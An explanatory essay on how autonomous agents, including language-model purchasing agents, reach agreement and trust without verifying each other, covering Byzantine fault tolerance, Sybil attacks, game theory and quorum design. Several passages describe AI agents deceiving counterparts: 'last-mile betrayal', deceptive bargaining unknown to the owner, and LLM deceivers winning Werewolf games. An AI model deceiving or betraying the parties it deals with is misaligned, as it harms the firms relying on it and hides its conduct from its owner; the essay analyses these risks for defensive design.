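# Agreement and trust among autonomous agents that cannot verify each other

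## What agents cannot check about one another

Autonomous agents are programs, machines or people that choose their own actions. They often have to make joint decisions or depend on one another's work without being able to inspect one another's internal workings. Computer scientists have studied this problem in malfunctioning computers since at least the early 1980s. Philosophers and game theorists have spent longer on the related problem of how self-interested parties come to rely on each other. Both problems now matter for language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to plan, act through software tools and adjust to the results.

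Suppose four building firms share a depot, and each has a purchasing agent. By six o'clock the agents must agree whether a shared truck will deliver on Tuesday or Thursday. One full truck costs less than several half-empty ones, and a firm whose agent has the wrong day gets no cement. The agents have never dealt with each other and can only exchange messages. One of them may have broken down, misread its order, or be working for a rival that wants the delivery to fail.

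The case is invented and slightly ahead of current practice. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of firms and found that few yet deliberately connect agents to one another. The components exist, though. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an AI agent to complete purchases for them.

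The difficulty would be mild inside one firm, because a single owner can read every agent's instructions and logs. Across firms, each owner can read only those of its own agents. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the same limit. In promise theory, a framework for describing cooperation among autonomous agents, no agent can observe another's interior or promise anything on another's behalf. So if agent B assures agent A that C will behave, A has learned B's opinion but has no commitment from C.

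### History, reliability and goals

Agent A wants to know what agent C has done before, whether C can do what it says, and what C is trying to bring about. Watching C gives A some evidence about each of these, but not enough to fully settle any of them.

An agent can forge its history. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers under many identities and uses them to praise each other, so that another agent checking references finds what looks like a popular trading partner. Reid and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or close to ninety agents per person. This doesn't prove fraud, since one person may honestly run many agents, but it makes the number of satisfied agents nearly worthless as a reference. Where nobody issues lasting identities, an agent can also escape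 its history by cheating and then returning under a new name. Cryptographic identities make a record harder to forge, but a newcomer still has no record to check.

Even a true record can mislead. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, meaning the model and its instructions, tools and guardrails. If C's owner swapped the model last week, C keeps its name and references, but those references describe the earlier system.

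Reliability varies by task. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* observes that two systems with the same overall score can have different strengths. Reid and colleagues separate capability, succeeding under given conditions, from reliability, succeeding consistently over repeated trials. They note that language models lose track of long tasks, react to small changes of wording and often misstate their own confidence. So C might compare prices very well but mishandle any delivery near a public holiday.

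A short record of success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets one order in a hundred wrong, with errors independent of one another, has about a 60% chance of completing fifty orders without a mistake. Ruling out an error rate that high with 95% confidence takes roughly 300 correct orders in a row, and that record is informative only to the extent that future orders resemble past ones. Two competent agents can also fail together if they interpret the same data differently. A field labelled "deadline" might mean the dispatch date at one firm and the arrival date at another, and neither agent would notice, because each acts sensibly on its own reading.

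Goals are the hardest of the three to check. A rival's agent has reason to behave well on small orders. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. Until then, it can behave exactly as an honest agent would. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 10% chance that C works for a rival, and suppose an honest agent and a patient rival would both have filled the first thirty small orders properly. After thirty good orders, A should still put the chance at 10%. A learns about C's goals only from situations where the two kinds of agent would act differently, and a rival's agent can avoid those situations until it is ready to defect. Even if C's owner is acting in good faith, an agent that interprets its instructions as it goes may bargain deceptively without its owner knowing.

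In practice, A often cannot tell these unknowns apart. If D sends a wrong date, A cannot tell whether the error was accidental or deliberate. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark built on the party game Werewolf, in which language-model agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent human players. The result reflects how well those models spot liars, and better models may improve on it. It still supports Reid and colleagues' advice to assume that any unfamiliar counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it looks. That advice is hard to fault on security grounds, but someone still has to order the cement by six without knowing whether to trust D's date.

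### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust an agent is to rely on it at some risk instead of checking it or protecting oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the trusting party must accept being vulnerable and count on the other's competence and willingness. A guarantee would make trust unnecessary, and past some point more monitoring means less trust. Agents also usually trust one another to do particular things, so A may trust C to pick a date but not to hold a deposit.

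Because trust is linked to checking, experimenters can measure it by counting checks. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), a study of six language models, measures trust by comparing how much an agent checks a partner with how much the same model checks when it has no memory of earlier games. Without that baseline, a model that never checks anyone would appear to be trusting.

Trustworthiness is a property of the other party, the extent to which it would actually do what those relying on it need. Ideally, trust and trustworthiness go together, but A can have good reasons to trust an agent that then betrays it. A can also refuse to deal with an honest agent because one truck arrived late. This error is harder to discover because A no longer deals with the only party that could prove it wrong, so its mistrust can continue after the cause has gone.

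Many philosophers think trust involves more than this. Annette Baier held that trust, unlike plain reliance, can be betrayed. Someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but has not been betrayed. Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest, arguing that trustworthy people make the other person's interests part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

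That objection still has some force for purchasing agents, even though they can't read motives. C's motive matters to A because it governs what C will do in situations that have not come up yet. A rival's agent filling its thirtieth small order, for example, is behaving well from the wrong motive. But A doesn't need C's goodwill. An agent that delivers out of self-interest, and will go on having that interest, is trustworthy enough to supply cement.

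### Agreement and faults

Agreement, which computer scientists also call consensus, means that all correct participants settle on the same value. Trust does not guarantee agreement. Four honest agents that trust each other can still split two and two between Tuesday and Thursday, with no rule for breaking the tie.

Agents can reach agreement without trusting any particular agent, as long as the number of bad agents stays below a limit. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger, some of whom are traitors. They need a procedure that leads every loyal general to the same plan whatever the traitors do. With unsigned messages, such a procedure exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so four purchasing agents can tolerate at most one traitor. The loyal agents don't need to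 find out which one it is.

The mildest failure in this literature is the crash fault, in which a participant stops permanently. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), studied systems with no shared clock and no limit on message delays, where nobody can tell a crashed participant from a very slow one. If one agent is silent, the others can wait for it, though it may have crashed, or go ahead without it, though it may be about to answer.

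A Byzantine agent may behave in any way. It can tell A "Tuesday" and B "Thursday", which is called equivocation, or follow the rules until the last message. It need not be malicious. Lamport and colleagues were concerned with computer components that malfunction and send conflicting information to different parts of a system. A procedure that withstands a Byzantine agent therefore also withstands one that is broken, confused or controlled by a rival, and A doesn't have to work out which it faces. However, the procedure relies on an assumed limit on the number of Byzantine agents. An agent that appears under several identities counts several times toward that limit, so uncertainty about the agents' histories makes the count uncertain too.

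Agreement is easy if any answer will do. Four agents that always answer "Tuesday" agree every time. Fischer and colleagues exclude such procedures by requiring that either answer be possible. A requirement that the agreed value be acceptable is called validity, and it has proved hard to define precisely. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from steering the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they conceded that "bad plan" is hard to define and did not attempt a definition.

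Later definitions differ in which values they allow the agents to agree on. Suppose the agents can choose any day, and the three correct ones propose Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday while the rival's agent proposes Sunday, when the depot is closed. One common rule applies only if all correct agents propose the same value, so it would allow Sunday. A stricter rule requires a value that some correct agent proposed, so it excludes Sunday. Neither rule protects the firms if all three correct agents have misread the calendar.

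A procedure needs liveness, the property that the group eventually reaches a decision, as well as agreement, because agents that never decide never disagree. An observer can point to the moment when two agents committed to different days, but can't prove at any moment that a decision will never come. In the cement example, the agents must also decide in time.

### The prisoner's dilemma

So far, correct agents have followed the procedure by definition, but agents that work for competing firms may have reasons not to. The standard model of this conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

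Suppose two of the purchasing agents decide at the same time whether to send each other an honest stock forecast. Each firm starts with a payoff of 1. Sending the forecast lowers the sender's payoff by 1, because it weakens the firm's bargaining position, and raises the receiver's by 2. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the same payoffs.

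| One agent's payoff | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two agents that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. An agent that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to defecting would rise from 2 to 3.

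In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by defecting even when it is certain the other will cooperate, so defection doesn't depend on mistrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

In a related game, the stag hunt, cooperation depends on trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each then gets 4. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Neither gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag, so each has to judge only how likely the other is to do so. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff when that chance is above three in four. Sharing a truck that benefits the firms only if all four join is a stag hunt with four hunters. With the same payoffs, and if the firms decide independently,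 each of the other three must be about 91% likely to join before joining makes sense. Doubt about the others can therefore be enough to keep firms from joining, even when their interests don't conflict.

When two agents act in turn, one has to trust and the other has to be trustworthy. David Hume described two farmers, one with corn ripe today and the other with corn ripe tomorrow. With the payoffs above, the farmer who is helped first gets 3 by staying at home the next day and 2 by returning the favour. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that only the help given first could count as trusting, while the help given in return would show that the trust was deserved. A firm that pays before delivery is in the same position as the farmer who has to help first.

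Repeated dealings change these incentives but also introduce noise, the chance that an action is carried out or perceived wrongly. At 5% noise per action, two agents that both intend to cooperate for ten rounds have only a 36% chance of avoiding any apparent defection. When a truck is late, the agents cannot tell whether traffic or a rival delayed it, and what they do next depends on which cause they assume.

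The evidence on all this comes from proofs, models, experiments and working systems. Proofs about agreement always hold under their assumptions about messages and the number of faulty participants, but a real group may not meet those assumptions. Models of repeated games show which patterns of trust or mistrust could sustain themselves, given payoffs that the modeller chose. Experiments record what particular people or language models did, usually in games much simpler than buying cement. Working systems handle real money and face real attackers, but few firms have connected their agents yet, so most of the evidence from working systems comes from older technology.

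## Proofs about agreement when some participants are faulty

### Two generals and one messenger

Honest agents can fail to coordinate just because messages might get lost. In a well-known puzzle, two generals hold hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and their only messenger may not get through. General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A can't tell that it arrived, so A waits for B to confirm. B confirms, but B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A won't move without it. So B waits for A to confirm the confirmation, and neither ever attacks.

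Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose a procedure worked once k + 1 messages had arrived. Whoever sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The generals only attack together, so the receiver must attack even if that message never came, and k messages would have been enough. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until the generals attack without any messages, which they can't do because they started without a plan.

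The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level. After A's first message, B knows about the attack, and after B's reply, A knows that B knows. Halpern and Moses show that generals who follow a correct procedure can attack only when the attack is common knowledge. They also show that if any message might get lost, messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without them.

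People in the same room can easily get common knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. If exactly two are muddy, each sees the other, so both already know that somebody is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Their father then announces aloud that at least one child is muddy and asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. Each then reasons that the other would have said yes if they had seen only clean foreheads, so their own forehead must be muddy. When the father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child privately instead, neither could have worked it out. Agents that only exchange messages have no obvious substitute for the father's public announcement.

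The purchasing agents can have common knowledge of a standing Tuesday delivery because it requires no messages. But if their messages can get lost, they can't move the delivery to Thursday and be certain that everyone will switch. The theorem rules out certainty, but most cement buyers don't need it. If each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of going missing, A can send ten and attack regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is then one in ten billion.

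### One traitor among three

In the Byzantine generals problem, every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone notices when an expected message is missing. But some participants may lie.

The problem came out of work on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. According to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), the designers at first naively assumed that processors could deal with a faulty one by majority vote. A faulty participant can defeat a simple vote by equivocating. Suppose A votes for Tuesday, B votes for Thursday, and C tells A "Tuesday" and B "Thursday". A counts two votes to one for Tuesday, and B counts two to one for Thursday.

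Correct agents can avoid this if they all end up with the same list of votes. Lamport and colleagues reduced that task to one in which a single commander sends an order to several lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions whatever the traitors do:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

A group that can do this can also hold a vote. Each agent takes a turn as commander and sends its own proposal as the order. Every correct agent then has the same list of proposals, with those from correct agents recorded accurately, and applies the same rule to it, such as taking the majority.

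Three agents can't meet both conditions if one of them may be a traitor. Let A be the commander, with B and C as lieutenants. Suppose first that A is loyal and orders Tuesday, but C is a traitor and tells B, "A told me Thursday." B must choose Tuesday, because a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander. Suppose instead that A is the traitor, and tells B Tuesday and C Thursday. C truthfully tells B, "A told me Thursday." B has received the same messages as before, so B must again choose Tuesday. But for all C can tell, A is loyal and B is lying, so C must choose Thursday, and the two loyal lieutenants pick different days.

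Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because a traitor can keep its story consistent however long the others keep asking. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give a rigorous proof in the earlier paper, which allows any number of rounds and constructs three situations that the participants cannot tell apart.

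The same limit applies to larger groups. If a procedure let nine agents cope with three traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating three of the agents. A single traitor among the generals would corrupt at most three simulated agents, so the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, N agents can tolerate f traitors only if N ≥ 3f + 1, which is the two-thirds rule. Tolerating two traitors therefore requires at least seven agents, and tolerating three requires at least ten.

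### Four agents reach agreement

Four agents are enough to reach agreement despite one traitor, using two rounds of messages. In the first round, the commander, A, sends a day to the lieutenants B, C and D. In the second, each lieutenant tells the other two which day it received. Each lieutenant then has three reports of A's order, one direct and two relayed, and takes the majority. It treats a missing message as a report of a default day fixed in advance, and uses that same day if there is no majority.

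Suppose first that D is the traitor. A orders Tuesday, but D tells B and C that the order was Thursday. Now suppose A is the traitor and sends Tuesday to B and C but Thursday to D.

| Traitor | Lieutenant | Heard from A | Heard from the other lieutenants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | Tuesday | Tuesday from C, Thursday from D | Tuesday |
| D | C | Tuesday | Tuesday from B, Thursday from D | Tuesday |
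| A | B | Tuesday | Tuesday from C, Thursday from D | Tuesday |
| A | C | Tuesday | Tuesday from B, Thursday from D | Tuesday |
| A | D | Thursday | Tuesday from B, Tuesday from C | Tuesday |

If D is the traitor, both loyal lieutenants obey the loyal commander. If A is the traitor, all three lieutenants choose Tuesday, even though A sent D a different day. Sending three different days wouldn't prevent agreement either, because every lieutenant would then have the same three reports, find no majority and use the default.

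B receives the same messages whether A or D is the traitor, so it can't tell which of them lied, though it decides correctly either way. That is enough if the only aim is to pick a day, but B is left with two suspects, and nothing in the procedure clears the innocent one before the next delivery.

Lamport and colleagues extend the procedure to any N ≥ 3f + 1 by having each lieutenant act as commander for the value it received. This step repeats, allowing for one fewer traitor each time, until it allows for none. The number of messages grows quickly. For each original commander, the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages with seven agents and two traitors, and 3,024 with ten agents and three traitors. By 1982 researchers had found procedures that need far fewer messages.

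Lamport and colleagues credit Fischer and Lynch with proving that any procedure that tolerates f traitors may need f + 1 rounds of messages. Later work extended this result to all messages, signed or not. A group that wants protection against ten traitors must therefore be ready for eleven rounds, even if everyone is honest.

### What signatures change

Among three agents, C could do damage because B couldn't check C's report of what A had said. Lamport and colleagues also consider signed orders that nobody can forge or alter and that anyone can check. C then can't invent an order from A, and if C stays silent, B still has A's signed order for Tuesday and obeys it. If A is the traitor and signs one order for Tuesday and another for Thursday, B and C show each other what they received. Both then hold the same two orders and apply the same rule to them, such as choosing the default day. They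 also learn that A cheated, because only A could have signed both orders, but agreement doesn't depend on their knowing this.

With up to f traitors, the agents pass each new order along for f + 1 rounds, adding their own signatures. An order that reaches B only in the last round carries f + 1 different signatures, so at least one signer is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else. All the loyal lieutenants therefore finish with the same set of orders, whatever the value of f.

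Even with signatures, a vote needs an honest majority, which requires N ≥ 2f + 1. Suppose two of four agents are Byzantine and propose Thursday, while the two correct agents propose Tuesday. Signatures ensure that the correct agents hold the same list, but it has two votes for each day and nothing on it shows which pair is honest. Lamport's later note on Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors sufficient with signatures, perhaps with voting in mind, although both papers prove that a single commander's order can get through with any number of traitors.

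The word "authentication" causes further confusion because writers use it both for knowing who sent a message and for having a signature that third parties can check. The 3f + 1 bound already assumes that agents know who is sending to them. For example, if B recognises C's voice on the telephone, B knows that C is speaking but can't check C's account of an earlier call from A. If A had sent C a signed letter instead, C could show it to B. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the 3f + 1 bound for "authenticated" channels, meaning that receivers can identify senders. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) calls a fault "authenticated" when messages carry signatures that other participants can't forge. A reader who confuses the two meanings could conclude that the bound both does and doesn't apply to authenticated messages.

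The difference matters for purchasing agents. An ordinary encrypted web connection lets B confirm that it is talking to C's firm. But both ends of the connection hold the keys that protect its messages, so either could make up a transcript afterwards. If B wants to show D what C promised, it needs C's signature on the promise itself.

Signatures also help when some agents can't contact each other directly. Without signatures, Anand and Pappas note, such a network needs more than N ≥ 3f + 1. The number of traitors, f, must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the rest. To tolerate one traitor, a message needs three separate routes, so that the receiver can trust the version that arrives by at least two of them. Four agents in a ring have only two routes between opposite corners, so they can't tolerate even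 one traitor. With signatures and a known limit on delays, Lamport and colleagues require only an unbroken chain of loyal agents between any two loyal agents. The ring meets this condition with one traitor because the other three agents still form a line.

### Late messages and quorums

Much of the benefit of signatures depends on messages arriving on time. Dwork and colleagues prove that when messages can be late by an unknown amount, agreement requires N ≥ 3f + 1 with or without signatures.

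Three agents, A, B and C, are trying to agree on a day, and B is Byzantine. A proposes Tuesday, C proposes Thursday, and messages between A and C are delayed. B tells A that it also wants Tuesday and tells C that it also wants Thursday. C appears to A to have crashed, and A must be able to decide without a crashed agent, so it settles on Tuesday with B. C likewise takes A for the crashed agent and settles on Thursday with B. B signed contradictory messages of its own but forged none. A and C will discover the contradiction when they compare the messages, but by then both will have decided.

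This is why practical protocols that use signatures still require 3f + 1 participants. They usually rely on a quorum, the number of matching votes needed for a decision to count. With four agents, one of which may be Byzantine, the quorum is three. Suppose one group of three votes for Tuesday and another for Thursday. Any two groups of three drawn from four agents share at least two members. At most one of those two is Byzantine, so at least one correct agent would have had to vote for both days. Correct agents don't do that, so the two decisions can't both happen.

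In a group of four agents, the quorum can't be larger than three, because the Byzantine agent may never vote and the other three must be able to form a quorum without it. In a group of three, the same reasoning limits the quorum to two. Two quorums of two may have only one member in common, and that member may be the Byzantine agent.

A quorum can have at most N − f members, since f agents may stay silent. Two quorums of that size share at least 2(N − f) − N = N − 2f members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is correct, N − 2f must be at least f + 1, which again gives N ≥ 3f + 1. Pease and colleagues had already used this kind of overlap in their 1980 proof, where any two sets of more than (N + f)/2 agents have more than f agents in common.

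Quorums prevent conflicting decisions within a single vote, but a vote may stall with two agents for each day, forcing the agents to vote again. If three had voted for Tuesday but only A had seen all three votes, A might decide on Tuesday and a new vote might then go to Thursday. Dwork and colleagues prevent this by making later votes depend on earlier ones. An agent decides on a value only after enough others have confirmed that they have switched to it, so that no different value can become acceptable afterwards.

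### Waiting for a decision

Nothing so far guarantees that a quorum of three will assemble. Fischer and colleagues proved that if message delays have no limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision when even one agent might crash. Their proof assumes that no agent lies and that every message to a working agent eventually arrives.

Their proof constructs a run that never ends. The group is undecided if it could still settle on either day, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The first step shows by contradiction that the group can start out undecided. If the agents' initial proposals always fixed the outcome, we could take a set of proposals that leads to Tuesday and change them one agent at a time until they led to Thursday. At some point, changing a single agent's proposal would flip the outcome. But that agent might crash before it sends anything. The others could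 not then detect the change, so they would reach the same decision with either proposal, which contradicts the assumption that the proposals fixed the outcome.

Fischer and colleagues next show that the group can stay undecided. Any message waiting for delivery can arrive, perhaps after some others, at a moment that leaves both days possible. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point depend on which of two messages arrived first. If the messages went to different agents, their order would make no difference. If both went to one agent, the others would still have to be able to decide without it, in case it had crashed, so their decision couldn't depend on which message it received first. Repeating this step for every waiting message gives an endless run in which all messages arrive and nobody decides. No agent crashes in this run, and the agents fail to decide only because their procedure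 has to allow for a crash.

The result is about liveness, so the agents may fail to choose a day at all, but they won't choose different ones. Fischer and colleagues say that it doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice. They suggest either requiring a decision only with probability 1 or making more realistic assumptions about timing.

Michael Ben-Or published a probabilistic protocol in 1983. When the agents are split, they toss coins to choose their next votes, and no fixed pattern of delays can block this forever. In a simplified version, three correct agents each toss a fair coin every round until all three coins match. The chance of a match is one in four each round, so the chance that the agents are still split after twenty rounds is about 0.3%. An endless split is possible but has probability zero.

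The other option is to assume partial synchrony, which Dwork and colleagues define in two versions. In the first, message delays have a limit, but the agents don't know what it is. In the second, agents know the limit, but it holds only from some unknown moment onwards, as when a network recovers from an outage. In the first version, agents can make each round longer than the last until rounds are longer than the maximum delay. Procedures designed for partial synchrony never let correct agents settle on different values, however slow the network gets, and they reach a decision once messages reliably arrive on time. The smallest groups for which such procedures exist are as follows.

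| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony | No limit on delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any number | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Any number | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

The last column applies to deterministic procedures. Under partial synchrony, even crash faults require that a majority of the agents keep working. With only 2f agents, each half could conclude that the other had crashed and decide without it.

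These results don't guarantee the cement agents a decision by six o'clock. Under partial synchrony, a decision is guaranteed only some time after the network recovers, which may not happen until seven. Agreeing to fall back on Tuesday if there is no decision by six doesn't solve this, because A might see the third vote for Thursday a minute before six while C's copy is still on its way. A would then order for Thursday and C for Tuesday, which is the same problem the two generals had.

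### Trimming extreme values

Requiring only approximate agreement, for example on a quantity or a price, doesn't reduce the number of agents needed. Lamport and colleagues show that if three generals, one of them a traitor, could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean attack and 2:00 to mean retreat. A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, one with 1:50 or later would retreat, and one in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy any decision already made. Since three generals with one traitor can't agree exactly, they can't agree approximately either.

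Approximate agreement has a simple solution when N ≥ 3f + 1. In each round, every agent sends its number to all the others, discards the f highest and f lowest of the numbers it holds, and computes a new number from the rest. Anand and Pappas describe this method and test it on language-model agents.

Suppose four agents are deciding how many tonnes a truck should carry. The correct agents A, B and C start at 10, 12 and 20. D is Byzantine and sends 0 to A, 100 to B and 14 to C. Each correct agent drops the highest and lowest of its four numbers and averages the two that remain.

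| Agent | Numbers held | Numbers kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 12, 20 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| B | 10, 12, 20, 100 | 12, 20 | 16 |
| C | 10, 12, 14, 20 | 12, 14 | 13 |

The gap between the correct agents has fallen from 10 tonnes to 5. With four agents and this rule, the gap at least halves in every round whatever D sends, so it is below 0.1 tonnes after seven rounds. If the correct agents had averaged all four numbers instead, A would have moved to 10.5 and B to 35.5.

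Trimming works because a number above every correct agent's number can only have come from a Byzantine agent. There are at most f such numbers, and they are among the f highest, so every agent discards them. The same reasoning applies to numbers below every correct agent's number. The remaining numbers therefore lie between the lowest and highest numbers that correct agents hold. D can still shift the result within that range, as it did by sending 14 to C.

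The filter also discards values from honest agents. A discarded C's 20 along with D's 0. If C was the only agent to know that a large order was coming in, its information had less effect on the result because nobody else had it. Trimming works only on values that can be ordered from lowest to highest, so it can help agents agree on a tonnage but not on which of three suppliers to use.

### What the proofs take for granted

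All these procedures need a value for f before they start. Anand and Pappas observe that a defender rarely knows the exact number of Byzantine agents, only an upper limit. A cautious guess requires more participants, since planning for three traitors instead of one takes ten agents instead of four. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agents get no warning. For example, if two of the four purchasing agents are working for rivals, the correct ones still count their votes, find a quorum and order the cement, possibly for different days.

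The number of faulty agents can also exceed the limit without any rival. If all four firms bought their agents from the same supplier, one bug could make all four faulty at once. Adding six more agents from that supplier would raise f in the formula from one to three without making the group much safer.

Each agent must also have only one identity, or a Sybil attack can break the limit. Suppose the rival registers six extra agents under invented company names. The group now appears to have ten members, so it allows for three traitors and sets its quorum at seven. The rival controls seven agents, its original and the six new ones, so it can pass any decision alone. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed that without a logically centralised authority such attacks are always possible, except under extreme assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well participants coordinate.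 *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate them completely. Certification depends on an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity, and the survey notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. Instead of counting participants, some systems weight votes by a scarce resource, such as the money each participant has deposited.

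Four building firms that share a depot can probably manage this, because they know each other's names and addresses. They would find it harder to rule out that two of them have the same owner. A marketplace open to any agent on the internet has no comparable list of names and addresses.

The proofs also define a correct agent as one that follows the specified procedure exactly, which is a stricter requirement than honesty. Two honest agents with identical lists can still order for different days if they break ties differently or use different default days. Under the theorem, at least one of them is faulty. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that majority voting among computers relies on all working processors producing the same output from the same input. Ordinary programs usually meet this condition, but language-model agents may not, since they can respond differently to the same text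 on two occasions. Their owners can avoid part of this problem by letting the model choose which day to propose and leaving the counting to conventional software.

That arrangement protects the vote count but does not ensure that the proposals are sound. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution guarantees only that every processor uses the same ones. In these proofs, an agent is correct if it follows every step, even if it votes for the wrong day.

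## Agents that follow the protocol but are mistaken or self-interested

Mistaken agents and self-interested agents don't fit well into the classical division between correct and Byzantine agents. A mistaken agent follows every step of the protocol but still votes for the wrong thing. A self-interested agent follows the protocol only as long as it benefits from doing so.

### Honest votes for a wrong action

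Suppose the building firms have a panel of ten agents, and a change to an order takes effect only once seven of them have signed it. Someone asks for 30 tonnes on a truck that may legally carry 20. The agents all consult the same out-of-date data sheet, and seven of them sign. The protocol has worked correctly even though the truck is overloaded, because every signature is genuine and no agent has equivocated.

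He and Yu (2026) study this kind of failure in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, where "honest" means only that the agents followed the protocol. In their example, a group of AI agents approves a request to give a software account write access to live systems, although the change breaks a rule that keeps those systems isolated.

A rule that decides only by who signed and what they signed can't prevent this. It must accept some set of votes, or it would never approve anything. The agents could cast those votes when the truck can carry the load, but they could also cast them when it can't, if they all make the same mistake. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it approves the overloaded truck too.

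The argument is elementary and applies equally to a committee of people. Its main use is to show what the firms have to add. He and Yu list a program that can check the action directly, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the action is sound, and a limit on how many agents will approve the same bad action. Ordinary software can compare a load with a legal maximum, so the firms shouldn't put that question to a vote. Software can't determine whether a building site will be ready on Thursday, and for questions like that the firms may have to rely on the limit on how many agents will make the same mistake.

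Adding copies of the same agent doesn't protect against errors they share. Suppose each of the ten agents wrongly approves 5% of bad orders. If they err independently, seven or more will approve the same bad order about once in 12 million. If all ten run the same model and misread the same clause, they approve the order together, so the rate is 5%, and another hundred copies wouldn't lower it. He and Yu prove more generally that when a single cause can make enough agents for a quorum err at once, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance of that cause occurring.

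### Choosing a quorum

He and Yu add two numbers to f, the limit on Byzantine agents. The first, e, is a limit on how many other agents will approve the same bad action. The second, u, is a limit on how many of them will fail to support a good one, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. The quorum, q, then has to meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that Byzantine and mistaken agents together can't approve a bad action.
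- q > (N + f)/2, so that any two quorums share a non-Byzantine agent and conflicting decisions can't both pass.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good action can pass even if every Byzantine agent withholds its vote.

Mistaken agents don't affect the condition on conflicting decisions, because each still votes only once. When e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the classical ones, and four agents with one traitor again need a quorum of three.

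The table shows which quorums are possible for panels with one Byzantine agent (f = 1) and two unusable votes (u = 2).

| Panel | N | e | q must exceed | q can be at most | Possible quorums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few shared mistakes | 10 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Many shared mistakes | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 | None |
| Five clones added that share the mistake | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 | None |
| Five agents added that don't share it | 15 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 9 to 12 |

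With six possible false approvals, the ten-agent panel needs a quorum of at least eight, but it can count on only seven votes for a good order. Adding clones doesn't close this gap, because each clone adds one vote for good orders and one for bad ones. The firms could tell their agents to reject anything doubtful, which should lower e but would raise u, because the agents would also reject more good orders.

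A designer could instead treat every mistaken agent as Byzantine and apply the 3f + 1 rule. That is safe against bad approvals, but with one Byzantine agent and three mistaken ones it requires 13 agents, when eight are enough to meet the three conditions.

Finding e and u is the difficult part. The firms would have to test the panel on orders whose right answers they already know, and the results would hold only for similar orders and for the same models, instructions and tools. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days and whenever a model changes. They also warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one bad approval in a million. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the firms would need about three million test cases without a failure.

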